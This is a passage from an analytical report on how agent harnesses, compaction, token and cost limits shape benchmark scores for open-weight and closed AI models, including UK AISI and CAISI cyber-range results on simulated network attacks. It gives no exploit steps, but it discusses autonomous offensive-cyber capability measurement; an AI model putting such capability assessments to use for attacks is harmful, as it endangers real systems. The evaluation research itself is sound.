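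In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how individual parts of a harness affect the score. They started with mini-SWE-agent, a bare loop with a command shell, and added one part at a time. They tested each setup on ProgramBench, where an agent can run a finished program but has to write its own version from scratch. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 45.1 in the bare loop. Dedicated tools for reading, writing and finding files added 3.5 points, and sub-agents designed for this kind of task added 4.5. A to-do list helped only slightly. General-purpose sub-agents lowered the score, and compaction reduced it by 3.9 points. All the parts together added 6.2 points. With two full products, OpenCode and Claude Code, the model scored 7.3 and 7.6 points higher than in the bare loop. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max showed the same pattern.

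The successful sub-agents had jobs such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's, so some of their gain came from knowledge of what the benchmark rewards. With compaction on, V4 Pro took 54 steps on average instead of 142, so it may have lost points because it finished too soon as well as because it lost information. But without compaction, a run has to stop when the task outgrows the context window. Hu and colleagues also switched off the models' reasoning mode and allowed 300 steps instead of the usual 1,000, which may have changed how much each part of the harness contributed to the score.

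### The pre-registered comparison on GAIA

GAIA is a set of general-assistant questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace registered the hypotheses and design of a harness comparison before collecting data, then ran five closed models in three harnesses in the first half of 2026. The first harness was a ReAct loop. In the second, a planner lists the next steps, an actor carries them out, and a rater accepts the answer or sends it back with a reason. In the third, a planner without tools writes one detailed plan and an executor follows it. The same model plays every role. Each combination had three attempts at 139 questions, 86 of them from the harder Level 2, where the results in per cent were:

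| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Planner, then executor | Gap | Gap without faulty runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 42.6 | 22.5 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 62.0 | 59.7 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 69.8 | 65.5 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 6 | 6 |

The last column excludes attempts that a software fault ended. There were 314 of these across both levels, all by Claude models in the two planning harnesses. The other columns count them as wrong. Excluding them doubles the gap for Opus to 28 points, the largest in the experiment.

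The real gap for Opus is likely between 14 and 28 points. The fault occurred when compaction had removed earlier web addresses from the history, which happens in long runs, and long runs are more likely on hard questions. Dropping the affected runs would therefore overstate the planning harnesses' scores, while counting them all as wrong understates those scores.

Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. On the easier Level 1 questions, the gaps between harnesses, excluding faulty runs, did shrink from Haiku to Sonnet to Opus (25, 13 and 3 points). On Level 2, they did not shrink steadily (26, 22 and 28 points). The best harness differed between developers. Opus did best with a rater and Gemini with a single plan, while Haiku did worse with a single plan than with no plan.

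A difference in tools complicates every comparison with ReAct. The ReAct agent had a web browser that it had to operate step by step, while the two planning harnesses had a search tool and a text editor. Starace calls the comparison between the planning harnesses the clean one because they shared the same tools. In that comparison, the Level 2 difference was 20 points for Haiku and 11 for Gemini, but only 2 to 4 for Sonnet, Opus and GPT-5.5. Most of Opus's large gain over ReAct could therefore have come from better web access.

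Starace also departed from the registered plan by running every model with reasoning off, because reasoning costs varied unpredictably in pilot runs. A model that reasons at length before each action can do some of its own planning and checking, so a separate planner or rater might add less. CAISI, by contrast, tested open models with the amount of reasoning their developers recommend. Because of this difference, and because Starace tested no open models, the 28-point figure is a poor estimate of how much ReAct lowered GLM-5.2's score.

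### METR's comparison with commercial harnesses

METR found almost no effect when it compared its own harnesses with the products developers have put the most effort into. METR measures an agent's time horizon, roughly the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Opus 4.5 had a longer horizon in Claude Code than in METR's ReAct agent in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 had a longer one in Codex than in METR's Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and less formal checks with several earlier models had also shown no major improvement.

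To check whether Claude Code had run out of tokens, METR raised the budget from 8 million to 32 million, but the preliminary result barely changed. Another possible explanation is that Claude Code and Codex are built for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its runs by offering further help, even though there was no user to reply. METR thinks small changes, such as prompting the models not to give up early, could make both products perform moderately better.

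The baselines were also stronger than "a simple harness" suggests, because METR compared each product with whichever of its two harnesses seemed to work better for that model. Its preliminary measurements indicated that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. The comparison is therefore good evidence that a simple harness can keep up with a commercial one when it is well matched to the model, but weaker evidence about a default harness that a tester uses for every model. DeepSeek-V3 kept repeating failed actions in METR's simplest harness, which shows that a default can be wrong for a particular model.

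*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger gap for a model from an earlier generation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified in a simple harness, while the best public harness known to use the same model scored 62.2%. The harness was not the only difference, since Pimpale and colleagues note that leaderboard entries typically use more computation per task and prompts written for the benchmark, for instance to isolate the bug, write tests and retry. The gain from a better harness on this benchmark has since shrunk. In leaderboard data that Hu and colleagues analysed, the OpenHands harness beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 5.5 points with Claude 4 Sonnet.

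### Whether rankings survive a change of harness

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) provides some support for stable rankings. It used data from eight benchmarks, 33 harnesses and more than 70 model configurations to try to predict agents' results on a full benchmark from a subset of its tasks. When the harness changed, the predicted scores became less accurate, but the predicted order of the agents stayed reliable. However, an agent here is a model and a harness together, so a subset of tasks can rank agents correctly even if the models would change places in a different harness.

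*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimates how closely two harnesses' rankings of the same models on the same tasks would agree, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The estimates ranged from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. Most of the benchmarks had data from only two harnesses, so the estimates are imprecise, and the lowest could plausibly be as high as 0.58. Adding more tasks would hardly help, because they would still be run with the same few harnesses.

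In small comparisons, chance variation can also look like a harness effect. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing only the harness moved GPT-4o's score by up to 27 points, but rerunning one Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent with no changes moved its score by 13 points, from 73% to 87%.

### Open-weight models in several harnesses

The most useful evidence bearing on CAISI's and AISI's results comes from tests of current open models in more than one harness. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) ran three models on 642 software repairs, and *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) ran two on 50 command-line tasks. Yao and colleagues used 274 general work tasks with partial credit, and *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) used electrical engineering problems. Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.2, *GLM-5.2-FP8*, gives two scores on Terminal-Bench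 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks.

| Source | Model | Harnesses | Lowest score | Highest score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dan and colleagues | GLM-5.3 | 3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 0.9 |
| | Kimi K3 | 3 | 96.0 | 97.7 | 1.7 |
| | Inkling | 3 | 84.1 | 91.6 | 7.5 |
| Hu and colleagues, software repair | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 | 33.7 | 34.3 | 0.6 |
| *GLM-5.2-FP8* | GLM-5.2 | 2 | 81.0 | 82.7 | 1.7 |
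| | GLM-5.1 | 2 | 63.5 | 69 | 5.5 |
| Vats and Golev | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 3 | 48 | 50 | 2 |
| | MiniMax M2.5 | 3 | 38 | 46 | 8 |
| Yao and colleagues | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7 | 64.3 | 69.5 | 5.2 |
| | GLM-5.3 | 7 | 61.8 | 70.3 | 8.5 |
| | Kimi K3 | 7 | 60.0 | 69.5 | 9.5 |
| | Qwen3.8-27B | 7 | 25.9 | 65.1 | 39.2 |
| *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* | Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 85 | 93 | 8 |
| | GLM-4.6 | 2 | 44 | 78 | 34 |

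Both of the very large differences come from a harness that did not suit the model or the job. Qwen3.8-27B's score fell sharply in a harness called Goose, where the model repeatedly called a "read" tool that Goose does not have. Goose offers a shell that can read text files, and other models used it. Even after Qwen found another way to open the files, it often failed to use what it learned to finish the work. GLM-4.6 lost its 34 points in Aider, a code-editing program, on tasks that required written answers. A tester who read a few transcripts would probably notice either problem.

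On software repair, the strongest open models' scores hardly depend on the harness. In Dan and colleagues' test, GLM-5.3 did about as well in mini-swe-agent, which has a single shell tool, as in two harnesses with structured tools for reading and editing. Scores above 95% left little room for improvement, but DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 33.7% and gained only 0.6 points. On longer coding work, richer harnesses can make results worse. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested four models on 58 chains of coding tasks. No model had a higher success rate in any of three alternative harnesses than in mini-swe-agent, and in five of the twelve comparisons the rate was clearly lower. GLM-5.3-Flash broke previously working features in 36–62% of chains in the other harnesses, compared with 26% in mini-swe-agent.

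The main exception is ProgramBench, where V4 Pro gained more than 7 points from a full product. Writing a program from scratch leaves more for a harness to organise than fixing a known bug does. A long cyber range may also leave more to organise, but none of these comparisons included one.

GLM-5.2's two scores are less informative than they look. The 81.0 comes from Terminus-2, a harness associated with the benchmark, and the 82.7 comes from a row Z.ai labels "best reported harness". The 82.7 appears to come from Z.ai's Claude Code run, which also removed the time limit and more than doubled the maximum reply length. Even with those advantages, the gain is one or two tasks out of 89. That row also lists Opus 4.8 at 78.9, well below its 85 in Terminus-2, so the row cannot be showing the best available harness for the closed models.

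Vats and Golev found that changing the harness can change how a model fails even when its score stays about the same. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved about half the tasks in each of their three harnesses. In Goose, they attributed 20 of its failures to reasoning and none to the agent accepting a wrong answer as finished. In OpenHands, they attributed 3 to reasoning and 6 to accepting a wrong answer, and another 6 runs hit the turn limit. If the way a model fails depends on the harness, a transcript from a single undisclosed harness can't show whether GLM-5.2's stalling in the multi-stage cyber tests is a weakness of the model itself. OpenCode also used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, though the two harnesses count tokens differently. Giving harnesses the same token budget may therefore not put them on equal terms.

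### Letting a model search for a better harness

Until recently, improving a harness took an engineer's time. Automated harness search gives the job to an AI agent, which reads the code, scores and logs of earlier harnesses and writes a new candidate. A program then tests the candidate on a set of tasks, and the cycle repeats. The searcher finally keeps the candidate with the best score, without having changed the model's weights.

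*Meta-Harness* (2026) used this method to raise Opus 4.6 to 76.4% on TerminalBench-2, compared with 74.7% for a strong harness built by hand. In *Task-CoEvolve*, Miyai, Aizawa and Yamasaki (2026) then ran the same kind of search on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rose from 34.8% in the better of two hand-built harnesses to 42.7%, and the closed model GPT-5.6 Luna rose from 52.8% to 62.9%. Miyai and colleagues got almost the same gains for far less money by testing each candidate on only a fifth of the tasks.

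Both papers used the same 89 tasks to search for harnesses and to score them. The best of many candidates may have scored well partly through luck or tricks that work only on those tasks, so the gains would probably be smaller on new tasks. Miyai and colleagues ran a cleaner test on text classification with gpt-oss-120B, keeping the final questions out of the search. Accuracy still rose from 41.6% with the better starting harness to 48.6% with a full search. Classifying text is much simpler than operating a computer, but the result shows that not all of the gain is overfitting.

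On Terminal-Bench, search unexpectedly widened the gap between Qwen, the open model, and Luna, the closed one. Qwen improved by about 8 points and Luna by about 10, so the gap grew from 18 points to 20. Qwen's original score understated what it could do, at least on those tasks, but the original comparison didn't put it at a disadvantage to Luna. One pair of models can't establish a pattern, and this Qwen model is far smaller than GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3.

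### Lebovic's tests and the pooling of models

Harness comparisons on cyber tasks are scarcer. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 tasks in a test by the security company Graphistry, while Claude Opus solved 35 in Graphistry's own harness. Both the model and the harness differ, so the result doesn't show how much either contributed.

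Noah Lebovic's tests in April 2026 show more clearly what a small tester can get from open models. They use ten penetration-testing scenarios based on vulnerabilities found in Lebovic's security work, including one at a major American bank. The vulnerabilities are not public, so a model could not have learned the answers from published accounts. A perfect score on a scenario means the agent found and exploited the flaw without help. Lebovic capped the context, sent "Keep going" messages, and reported scores after 5 million and 25 million tokens.

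Lebovic (2026) reports in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that GLM 5.1 did better than Claude Opus 4.6 on these tests but worse than the newer Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Four days later, in *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities* (2026), Lebovic added DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was weaker than GLM 5.1 on its own but approached the scenarios differently. When Lebovic took the better of the two models' results on each scenario, the pooled score matched that of Opus 4.7.

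Pooling the GLM and DeepSeek results gives the open models two attempts at each scenario, while Opus had one. A model with an even chance of solving a scenario on each independent run has an expected score of 50% with one attempt and 75% with the better of two, so a second attempt can raise the score without a second model. To show that the difference between GLM and DeepSeek matters, Lebovic would have had to compare the pair with two runs of GLM 5.1 alone. Comparing the pair with Opus at equal effort would also require two runs of Opus. Each published result comes from a single run of ten scenarios, so one lucky success could change a ranking.

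Lebovic acknowledges that pooling doubles the token budget but considers it fair because of the cost. A full run of V4 Pro cost $3.57, compared with $129.24 for Opus 4.7, and money limits most users more than a token count does. On that view, it would have been fair to give the open models many more attempts. Taking the best result is also realistic for this kind of task, because someone who tries two agents on a system can see whether either got in. Taking the best partial score is harder to justify, because only the grader has access to those scores. Lebovic also warns that the ten scenarios don't cover the full range of a model's abilities.

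Even with these doubts, the pooled result shows a gap in the official evaluations, which score one model at a time even though anyone who downloads GLM can also download DeepSeek. Closed models can be pooled the same way, but far fewer people would do it at Opus 4.7's prices.

### Whether open models are more sensitive than closed ones

Yao and colleagues provide the best data on whether a poor harness lowers open models' scores more than closed models' scores, because they ran three closed models and seven open ones in the same seven harnesses. The gap between a model's best and worst harness was 5.0 to 6.6 points for the closed models, all versions of GPT-5.6, and 5.1 to 9.5 points for the larger open models (two each from Z.ai and DeepSeek, plus Kimi K3). Without Nanobot, the worst harness for six of the ten models, the gap was 2.6 to 3.3 points for the closed models and 3.5 to 9.5 for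 the larger open ones, so the ranges no longer overlap.

That is suggestive, but leaving out Nanobot is a choice made after seeing the results. Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once, and with six or seven harnesses, chance alone would produce a spread of perhaps a few points. Stronger models generally varied less, so the open models may have been more sensitive because they were somewhat weaker, not because they were open. Three versions of GPT-5.6 also can't represent closed models as a group, and in Starace's experiment the Claude models' scores changed most.

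Changing the harness can greatly change the published gap for one open model and barely change it for another. In Claude Code, Kimi K3 scored 11.6 points below GPT-5.6 Sol, but with each model in its best harness, the gap was 3.6 points. Testing both in Claude Code would have treated them identically but overstated the gap by 8 points. For GLM-5.3, the gap was 2.9 points in Claude Code and 2.7 with each model in its best harness. The models' order stayed the same in all of these cases. *RefCraft* (2026) tested three harnesses on 32 web-development tasks, and GPT-6 Astra stayed ahead of Kimi K3 in all three.

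Open models could plausibly do worse in harnesses built by other developers. OpenAI and Anthropic optimise Codex and Claude Code for their own models, and a developer can also train a model to work well in a particular harness. But CAISI's ReAct agent was not built by a model developer, so closed models lose their most obvious advantage there. None of these comparisons ran GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 in both that agent and a richer harness alongside a closed model, so it is untested whether the choice of harness put open models at a disadvantage in the official scores.

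## Token, turn and cost limits

In any harness, a run ends when it uses up its budget. CAISI allowed agents 1 million weighted tokens per task on two of its benchmarks, and UK AISI allowed 100 million tokens per run on its cyber ranges. The two institutes count tokens differently, so for a long run, AISI's limit is only about two to three and a half times CAISI's.

### Why agents use so many tokens

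A language model keeps no memory between requests, so the harness resends the whole conversation at every turn. Most of an agent's input is therefore repeated text, and the total input grows with the square of the number of turns.

Suppose an agent writes 500 tokens per turn and receives 1,500 new ones, such as the output of a command (both numbers are invented). On the first turn it reads 1,500 tokens. On the second it reads those again, plus its own 500 and another 1,500, which makes 3,500. By turn 100, a single request contains 199,500 tokens. After n turns, the agent has read and written this many raw tokens:

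raw(n) = 1,000n² + 1,000n

Rereading is much cheaper than this count suggests, because a serving program can store its work on the earlier part of a conversation and reuse it. CAISI's formula gives rereading a small weight:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

A new input token counts in both input terms, so it costs 25% as much as an output token the first time and 2% each time after that. CAISI does not explain the weights, but they resemble commercial price lists that offer a discount for stored text. For the example agent, the formula becomes:

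weighted(n) = 20n² + 855n

The agent reaches 1 million weighted tokens after 203 turns. By then it has written about 100,000 tokens, received 300,000 new ones and read 41 million in total. Even weighted at 2%, reading old and new text uses more than 80% of the budget.

The next table applies both formulas to the published limits, assuming that UK AISI counts all input, including text the model rereads, as McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues did in a 2026 AISI study described below. PortBench is CAISI's private test of translating programs between languages. CTF-Archive is CAISI's set of capture-the-flag challenges, in which an agent proves it has broken into a system by retrieving a hidden string.

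| Published limit | Turns for the example agent | Raw tokens | Weighted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, short cyber tasks: 2.5M tokens | 49 | 2.5M | 0.09M |
| CAISI, SWE-bench Verified: 500k weighted tokens | 138 | 19M | 0.5M |
| CAISI, PortBench and CTF-Archive: 1M weighted tokens | 203 | 41M | 1M |
| CAISI, ExploitBench: 300 messages | 300 | 90M | 2.1M |
| UK AISI, cyber ranges: 100M tokens | 315 | 100M | 2.3M |

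AISI's 2.5 million looks more generous than CAISI's 1 million, but it gives this agent only a quarter as many turns.

Compaction changes these figures by keeping the conversation short. If the harness replaces the history with a 10,000-token summary whenever it reaches 130,000 tokens, CAISI's 1 million weighted tokens last about 400 turns instead of 203. AISI's 100 million tokens last nearly 1,400 turns and equal about 3.4 million weighted tokens.

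One critic of the Kimi K3 results argued online that AISI's 100 million tokens amount to only about 5 million in other evaluations, because AISI counts rereading. This is partly right. If each token is counted only once, the example agent's 100-million-token run comes to 0.6 million tokens without compaction and about 3 million with it. An agent with compaction that handled 3,500 new tokens per turn instead of 2,000 would reach the claimed 5 million. But the conversion doesn't apply to evaluations that also count rereading.

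The conversion also doesn't show that the limit put Kimi K3 at a disadvantage, since AISI counts closed models' tokens the same way. K3 would be at a disadvantage if it wrote more per turn than the other models. Without compaction, a model that writes 2,000 tokens per turn and keeps them in the history gets 238 turns from AISI's 100 million tokens instead of 315, and 138 turns from CAISI's 1 million instead of 203. The UK AISI and CAISI assessment does not report how much each model wrote, so readers can't tell whether K3 wrote more.

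### How success grows with the budget

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes experiments that AISI and Irregular ran on their private cyber tasks. AISI limited each attempt to 50 million total tokens, and Irregular limited each to 1,000 turns. Both used compaction or a similar method. With compaction as in the earlier example, 1,000 turns would use about 73 million tokens, so the two limits are roughly the same size.

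Success kept rising as the budgets grew, and it rose more for models released since November 2025 than for older ones. About 8% of AISI's tasks yielded a solution only when the budget went from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points, which gives a simple formula:

S(B) = a + b log₂(B)

S is the success rate and B is the budget in millions of tokens. The constant a is the success rate at 1 million tokens, and b is the gain from each doubling. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. Those budgets are 4.6 doublings apart, so b is about 5.4 points. The next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt, and the 5.4 after that would take another 100 million. The formula can hold only over a limited range, since a success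 rate can't exceed 100%.

AISI notes that the finding covers only cyber tasks. It also notes that there were enough attempts to show that success rises with the budget, but too few to estimate success rates precisely. AISI can't say exactly how much of the gain comes from the harness and how much from the model, although newer models gained more than older ones with the same type of harness.

### Reading a plateau

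If b falls towards zero as the budget grows, the curve has reached a plateau and more tokens of the same kind will add little. If the curve is still climbing where the test stops, the score is only a lower bound.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) turned this into a test in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They compared the score at the full budget with the score at half that budget, and called growth weak if it was below 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens. On AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving faster than that at 50 million tokens.

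However, the threshold of one point per tenfold increase is very low, equal to 0.3 points per doubling. With five attempts at each of 71 tasks, a model would meet it if two of its 355 attempts succeeded in the second half of the budget. The result rules out a completely flat curve, but it doesn't show that large gains remain for every model.

The same study measured six closed models on five benchmarks outside cyber security. It compared the top of the usual range of published budgets with a larger one. Dividing each gain by the number of doublings makes the benchmarks easier to compare:

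| Benchmark | Usual budget | Larger budget | Average gain (points) | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1M | 10M | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3M | 10M | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64k | 5M | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16M | 30M | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16k | 10M | 0.3 | 0.03 |

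McFadyen and colleagues conclude that raising the budget above its usual level would improve scores little on either software benchmark. The SWE-Bench Pro results fit that conclusion, but TerminalBench scores rose little mainly because the budget increased by only about a third. Per doubling of the budget, they rose almost as much as FrontierMath scores, though the FrontierMath estimate is based on only 12 problems.

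The SWE-Bench Pro result suggests that a larger budget would not raise CAISI's scores on SWE-bench Verified by much. CAISI's budget of 500,000 weighted tokens gives the example agent about 19 million raw tokens, and SWE-Bench Pro scores hardly changed beyond 16 million. However, the two benchmarks differ, and McFadyen and colleagues tested no open models.

A flat curve can also be an artefact of the test. A turn cap, a timeout or poor handling of the history can stop progress before the tokens run out. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) describes another cause, a low cap on the original runs. It took completed runs on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, and calculated which would have failed under a limit of $0.80 each. DeepSeek V4 Pro's score hardly changed, but its original runs already had a low cap, so there was little spending above $0.80 to remove. Testers have to run the model again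 to learn the effect of a larger budget, because existing logs only let them calculate the effect of a smaller one.

A tester who has logs from only one budget might wrongly conclude that extra tokens are useless. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) ran the same tasks at several budgets and found that larger budgets raised scores, in one case by 43.4 points. Yet within any one budget, models scored lower on the tasks where they used the most tokens, because hard tasks take longer and fail more often.

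*Beyond Success Rate* found no meaningful improvement from more money or more tool calls on a set of defensive security tasks. The same budget can be ample for one benchmark and far too small for another, and readers often can't check which applies. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 sources that reported setups or scores for their benchmarks, and 42 gave no token limit. According to *CT0* (2026), an agent's score without a stated budget "measures the budget as much as the model".

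### Whether larger budgets help open models more

SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 on 101 tasks from CyberGym, a benchmark in which agents reproduce known vulnerabilities in real software. Secondary accounts of the test give these scores:

| Model | 2M tokens | 50M tokens | Gain | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 36.6% | 76.2% | 39.6 | 8.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.4% | 88.1% | 32.7 | 7.0 |

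GLM-5.2 more than doubled its score when given a larger token budget, with no change to its weights. The 2-million-token result alone therefore badly understates what the model can do on these tasks. If its score rises by the same amount with each doubling of the budget, GLM-5.2 needs about 9 million tokens to match GPT-5.5's score at 2 million.

The gap between the models shrank from 19 tasks to 12, which is weak evidence that the smaller budget was unfair to GLM-5.2. With 101 tasks, a change of that size could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.5 also had little room to improve, with only 12 tasks unsolved at 50 million tokens. The later discussion of how far published results understate what the models can do converts these scores to odds, which allow for that ceiling.

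A limit in hours is harder to interpret. In *CyberFactory* (2026), GLM-5.2 solved 43.3% of CyberGym tasks with a limit of one hour per task. This score is between SaferAI's two scores, but the harness and selection of tasks may differ. The number of tokens a model can use in an hour also depends on how fast its servers run, so slow hosting can lower an open model's score even if the tester serves it correctly.

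*Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) examines turn limits on a cybersecurity benchmark whose published limit is 70 messages. At that limit, the leading open and closed models were too close to separate. With enough turns, GLM-5.3-flash scored 0.74, ahead of Grok-4.6 at 0.71 and Claude Opus 5 at 0.69. These leads are fragile, because another GLM-5.3-flash run, made entirely at the higher limit, would have put the model third, behind Kimi K3 and Grok-4.6 by margins that could be zero. The 70-message limit had not held back most of the closed models, since five of the seven never reached the cap in an earlier test at a lower budget.

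Larger budgets may also favour closed models. McFadyen and colleagues found that, among the ten models in AISI's capture-the-flag data, newer ones gained much more from each increase in tokens. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also reports that recent models benefit disproportionately from higher limits. If GLM-5.2 behaves like a closed model from several months earlier, the newest closed models should pull further ahead of it as budgets grow.

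The most direct check of whether token limits affect the gap between open and closed models is in a UK AISI footnote. In AISI's main comparison, each model had 2.5 million tokens per attempt at 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, and V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5. These matches stayed the same when AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 tasks, so the twentyfold increase didn't noticeably change how far the open models lagged.

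This is good evidence against a large relative underestimate on short tasks, but the check is coarse. The matching closed models came out months apart, so an open model could gain or lose several points and still be closest to the same closed model. AISI also changed the tasks along with the budget, and did not publish the new scores in that account.

The scores at 2.5 million tokens still understate what the models can do. AISI deliberately keeps the limit low so that it can compare models over time, because the best ones would otherwise solve nearly everything. Even under this limit, GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six tasks that would take a human expert more than eight hours, and it always solved the sixth too once AISI removed the limit.

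### Where models stop on "The Last Ones"

"The Last Ones" is AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network. It has 32 steps across about 20 hosts, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The next table shows UK AISI and CAISI's results for Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and the leading US models. It also includes earlier results from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* and its later account of a newer version of Mythos Preview.

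| Model | Average steps reached | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | None reported |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | None |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Not stated | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Not stated | 3 of 10 |
| Leading US models in the Kimi K3 assessment | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was already behind the best closed models when it came out.

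Kimi K3's runs varied widely around their average. One reached step 32, so the other nine must have averaged about 15. That run shows that K3 can finish the range, but one success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. Its last tokens brought little progress, whereas its average should still have been climbing at the end of the run if it had only run out of tokens. Doubling the limit would therefore probably not have helped much in the same harness.

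It is still unclear whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long task. A missing skill would be the most likely cause if all ten runs stopped at the same step, but difficulty sustaining a long task would be more likely if they stopped at different steps after similar amounts of work. AISI shows the average and the range between the best and worst runs, which is not enough to distinguish the two.

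Because the steps are chained, a score also doesn't measure what a model could do beyond the step where it gets stuck. In another AISI range, Cooling Tower, agents have to get through ordinary office systems before they reach industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the office systems, and AISI warned that this didn't show the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The newer version completed the whole range in 3 of 10 attempts. GLM-5.2's score of 11 likewise doesn't measure its ability on steps 13 to 32, some of which it might manage if it started there.

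Budget is a better explanation for some of the other models. McFadyen and colleagues tested five closed models on "The Last Ones" and found that three were still improving at 100 million tokens. Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low score and the newer Mythos Preview near the top. The published accounts don't report whether Kimi K3's score was still rising at the limit, which would help show whether its average of 17 is too low.

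### Equal tokens or equal cost

Giving every model the same number of tokens ignores large differences in price. UK AISI estimated what a 100-million-token range run would cost at each developer's advertised prices:

| Model | Cost of one run | Runs for $85 | Tokens for $85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | $85 | 1 | 100M |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | 1.8 | 185M |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.19 | 71 | 7.1 billion |

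At equal cost, GLM-5.2 gets a little less than one extra doubling of its token budget. If its CyberGym rate of 8.5 points per doubling applied, that would add 7 or 8 points. It might add nothing on "The Last Ones", where the model had already stalled. V4 Pro gets six extra doublings, which puts its budget far beyond any at which AISI has tested the formula for S(B).

Prices per token don't show how many tokens a model needs to finish a task. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, UK AISI reported costs per task of $15.17 for Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and $12.50 for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for V4 Pro. Opus 4.6 cost 2.5 times as much as GLM-5.2 per solved task but only 1.8 times as much per range run, which suggests that GLM-5.2 used fewer tokens than Opus 4.6 on the short tasks. Opus 4.5 cost 45 times as much as V4 Pro per solved task and 71 times as much per range run,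 so V4 Pro probably used more tokens than Opus 4.5. These comparisons cover only tasks that were easy for both models.

AISI's own costs for the open models may have differed from these prices. Someone who rents hardware to run the weights pays by the hour, so each token costs much more if the hardware often sits idle.

A tester can also set the limit in dollars from the start. *APEX-Accounting* converts each dollar budget into a token limit for each model, assuming that 90% of tokens are input and 10% are output. That assumption can be inaccurate for long runs. In the example at the start of this section, output is less than 1% of the raw tokens, and most of the input is text the agent rereads, which many companies charge less for. A dollar would buy that agent many more tokens than the conversion allows, and the size of the error would depend on each company's prices.

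Equal token limits suit questions about the models themselves, such as how much progress each makes from the same amount of text. For questions about users with limited money, equal cost limits are more suitable, and they generally favour open models. In *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights*, GLM-5.3-flash cost $2 per run, Grok-4.6 $28 and Opus 5 $50. The price difference isn't due to chance, though GLM-5.3-flash's lead in score may be.

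### Repeated attempts

A cheap model can also try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If Kimi K3's true completion rate on "The Last Ones" is 10%, it has a 65% chance of finishing at least once in ten runs and an 88% chance in twenty. But the 10% estimate comes from a single success. If the true rate is 1%, the chance of finishing at least once in twenty runs is only 18%.

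The formula is even less reliable for a whole benchmark, because p differs from task to task. AISI's imagined model scores 5% at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. An evaluator could use 50 million tokens for one long attempt or 25 short ones. With p set to 5%, the formula gives the short attempts a 72% chance of at least one success, compared with 30% for the long attempt. The 72% figure is correct only if every task has the same 5% chance. If the model always solves 5% of the tasks within 2 million tokens and never solves the rest, 25 short attempts still score 5%. The true figure will lie between 5% and 72%, but the average score isn't enough to determine it.

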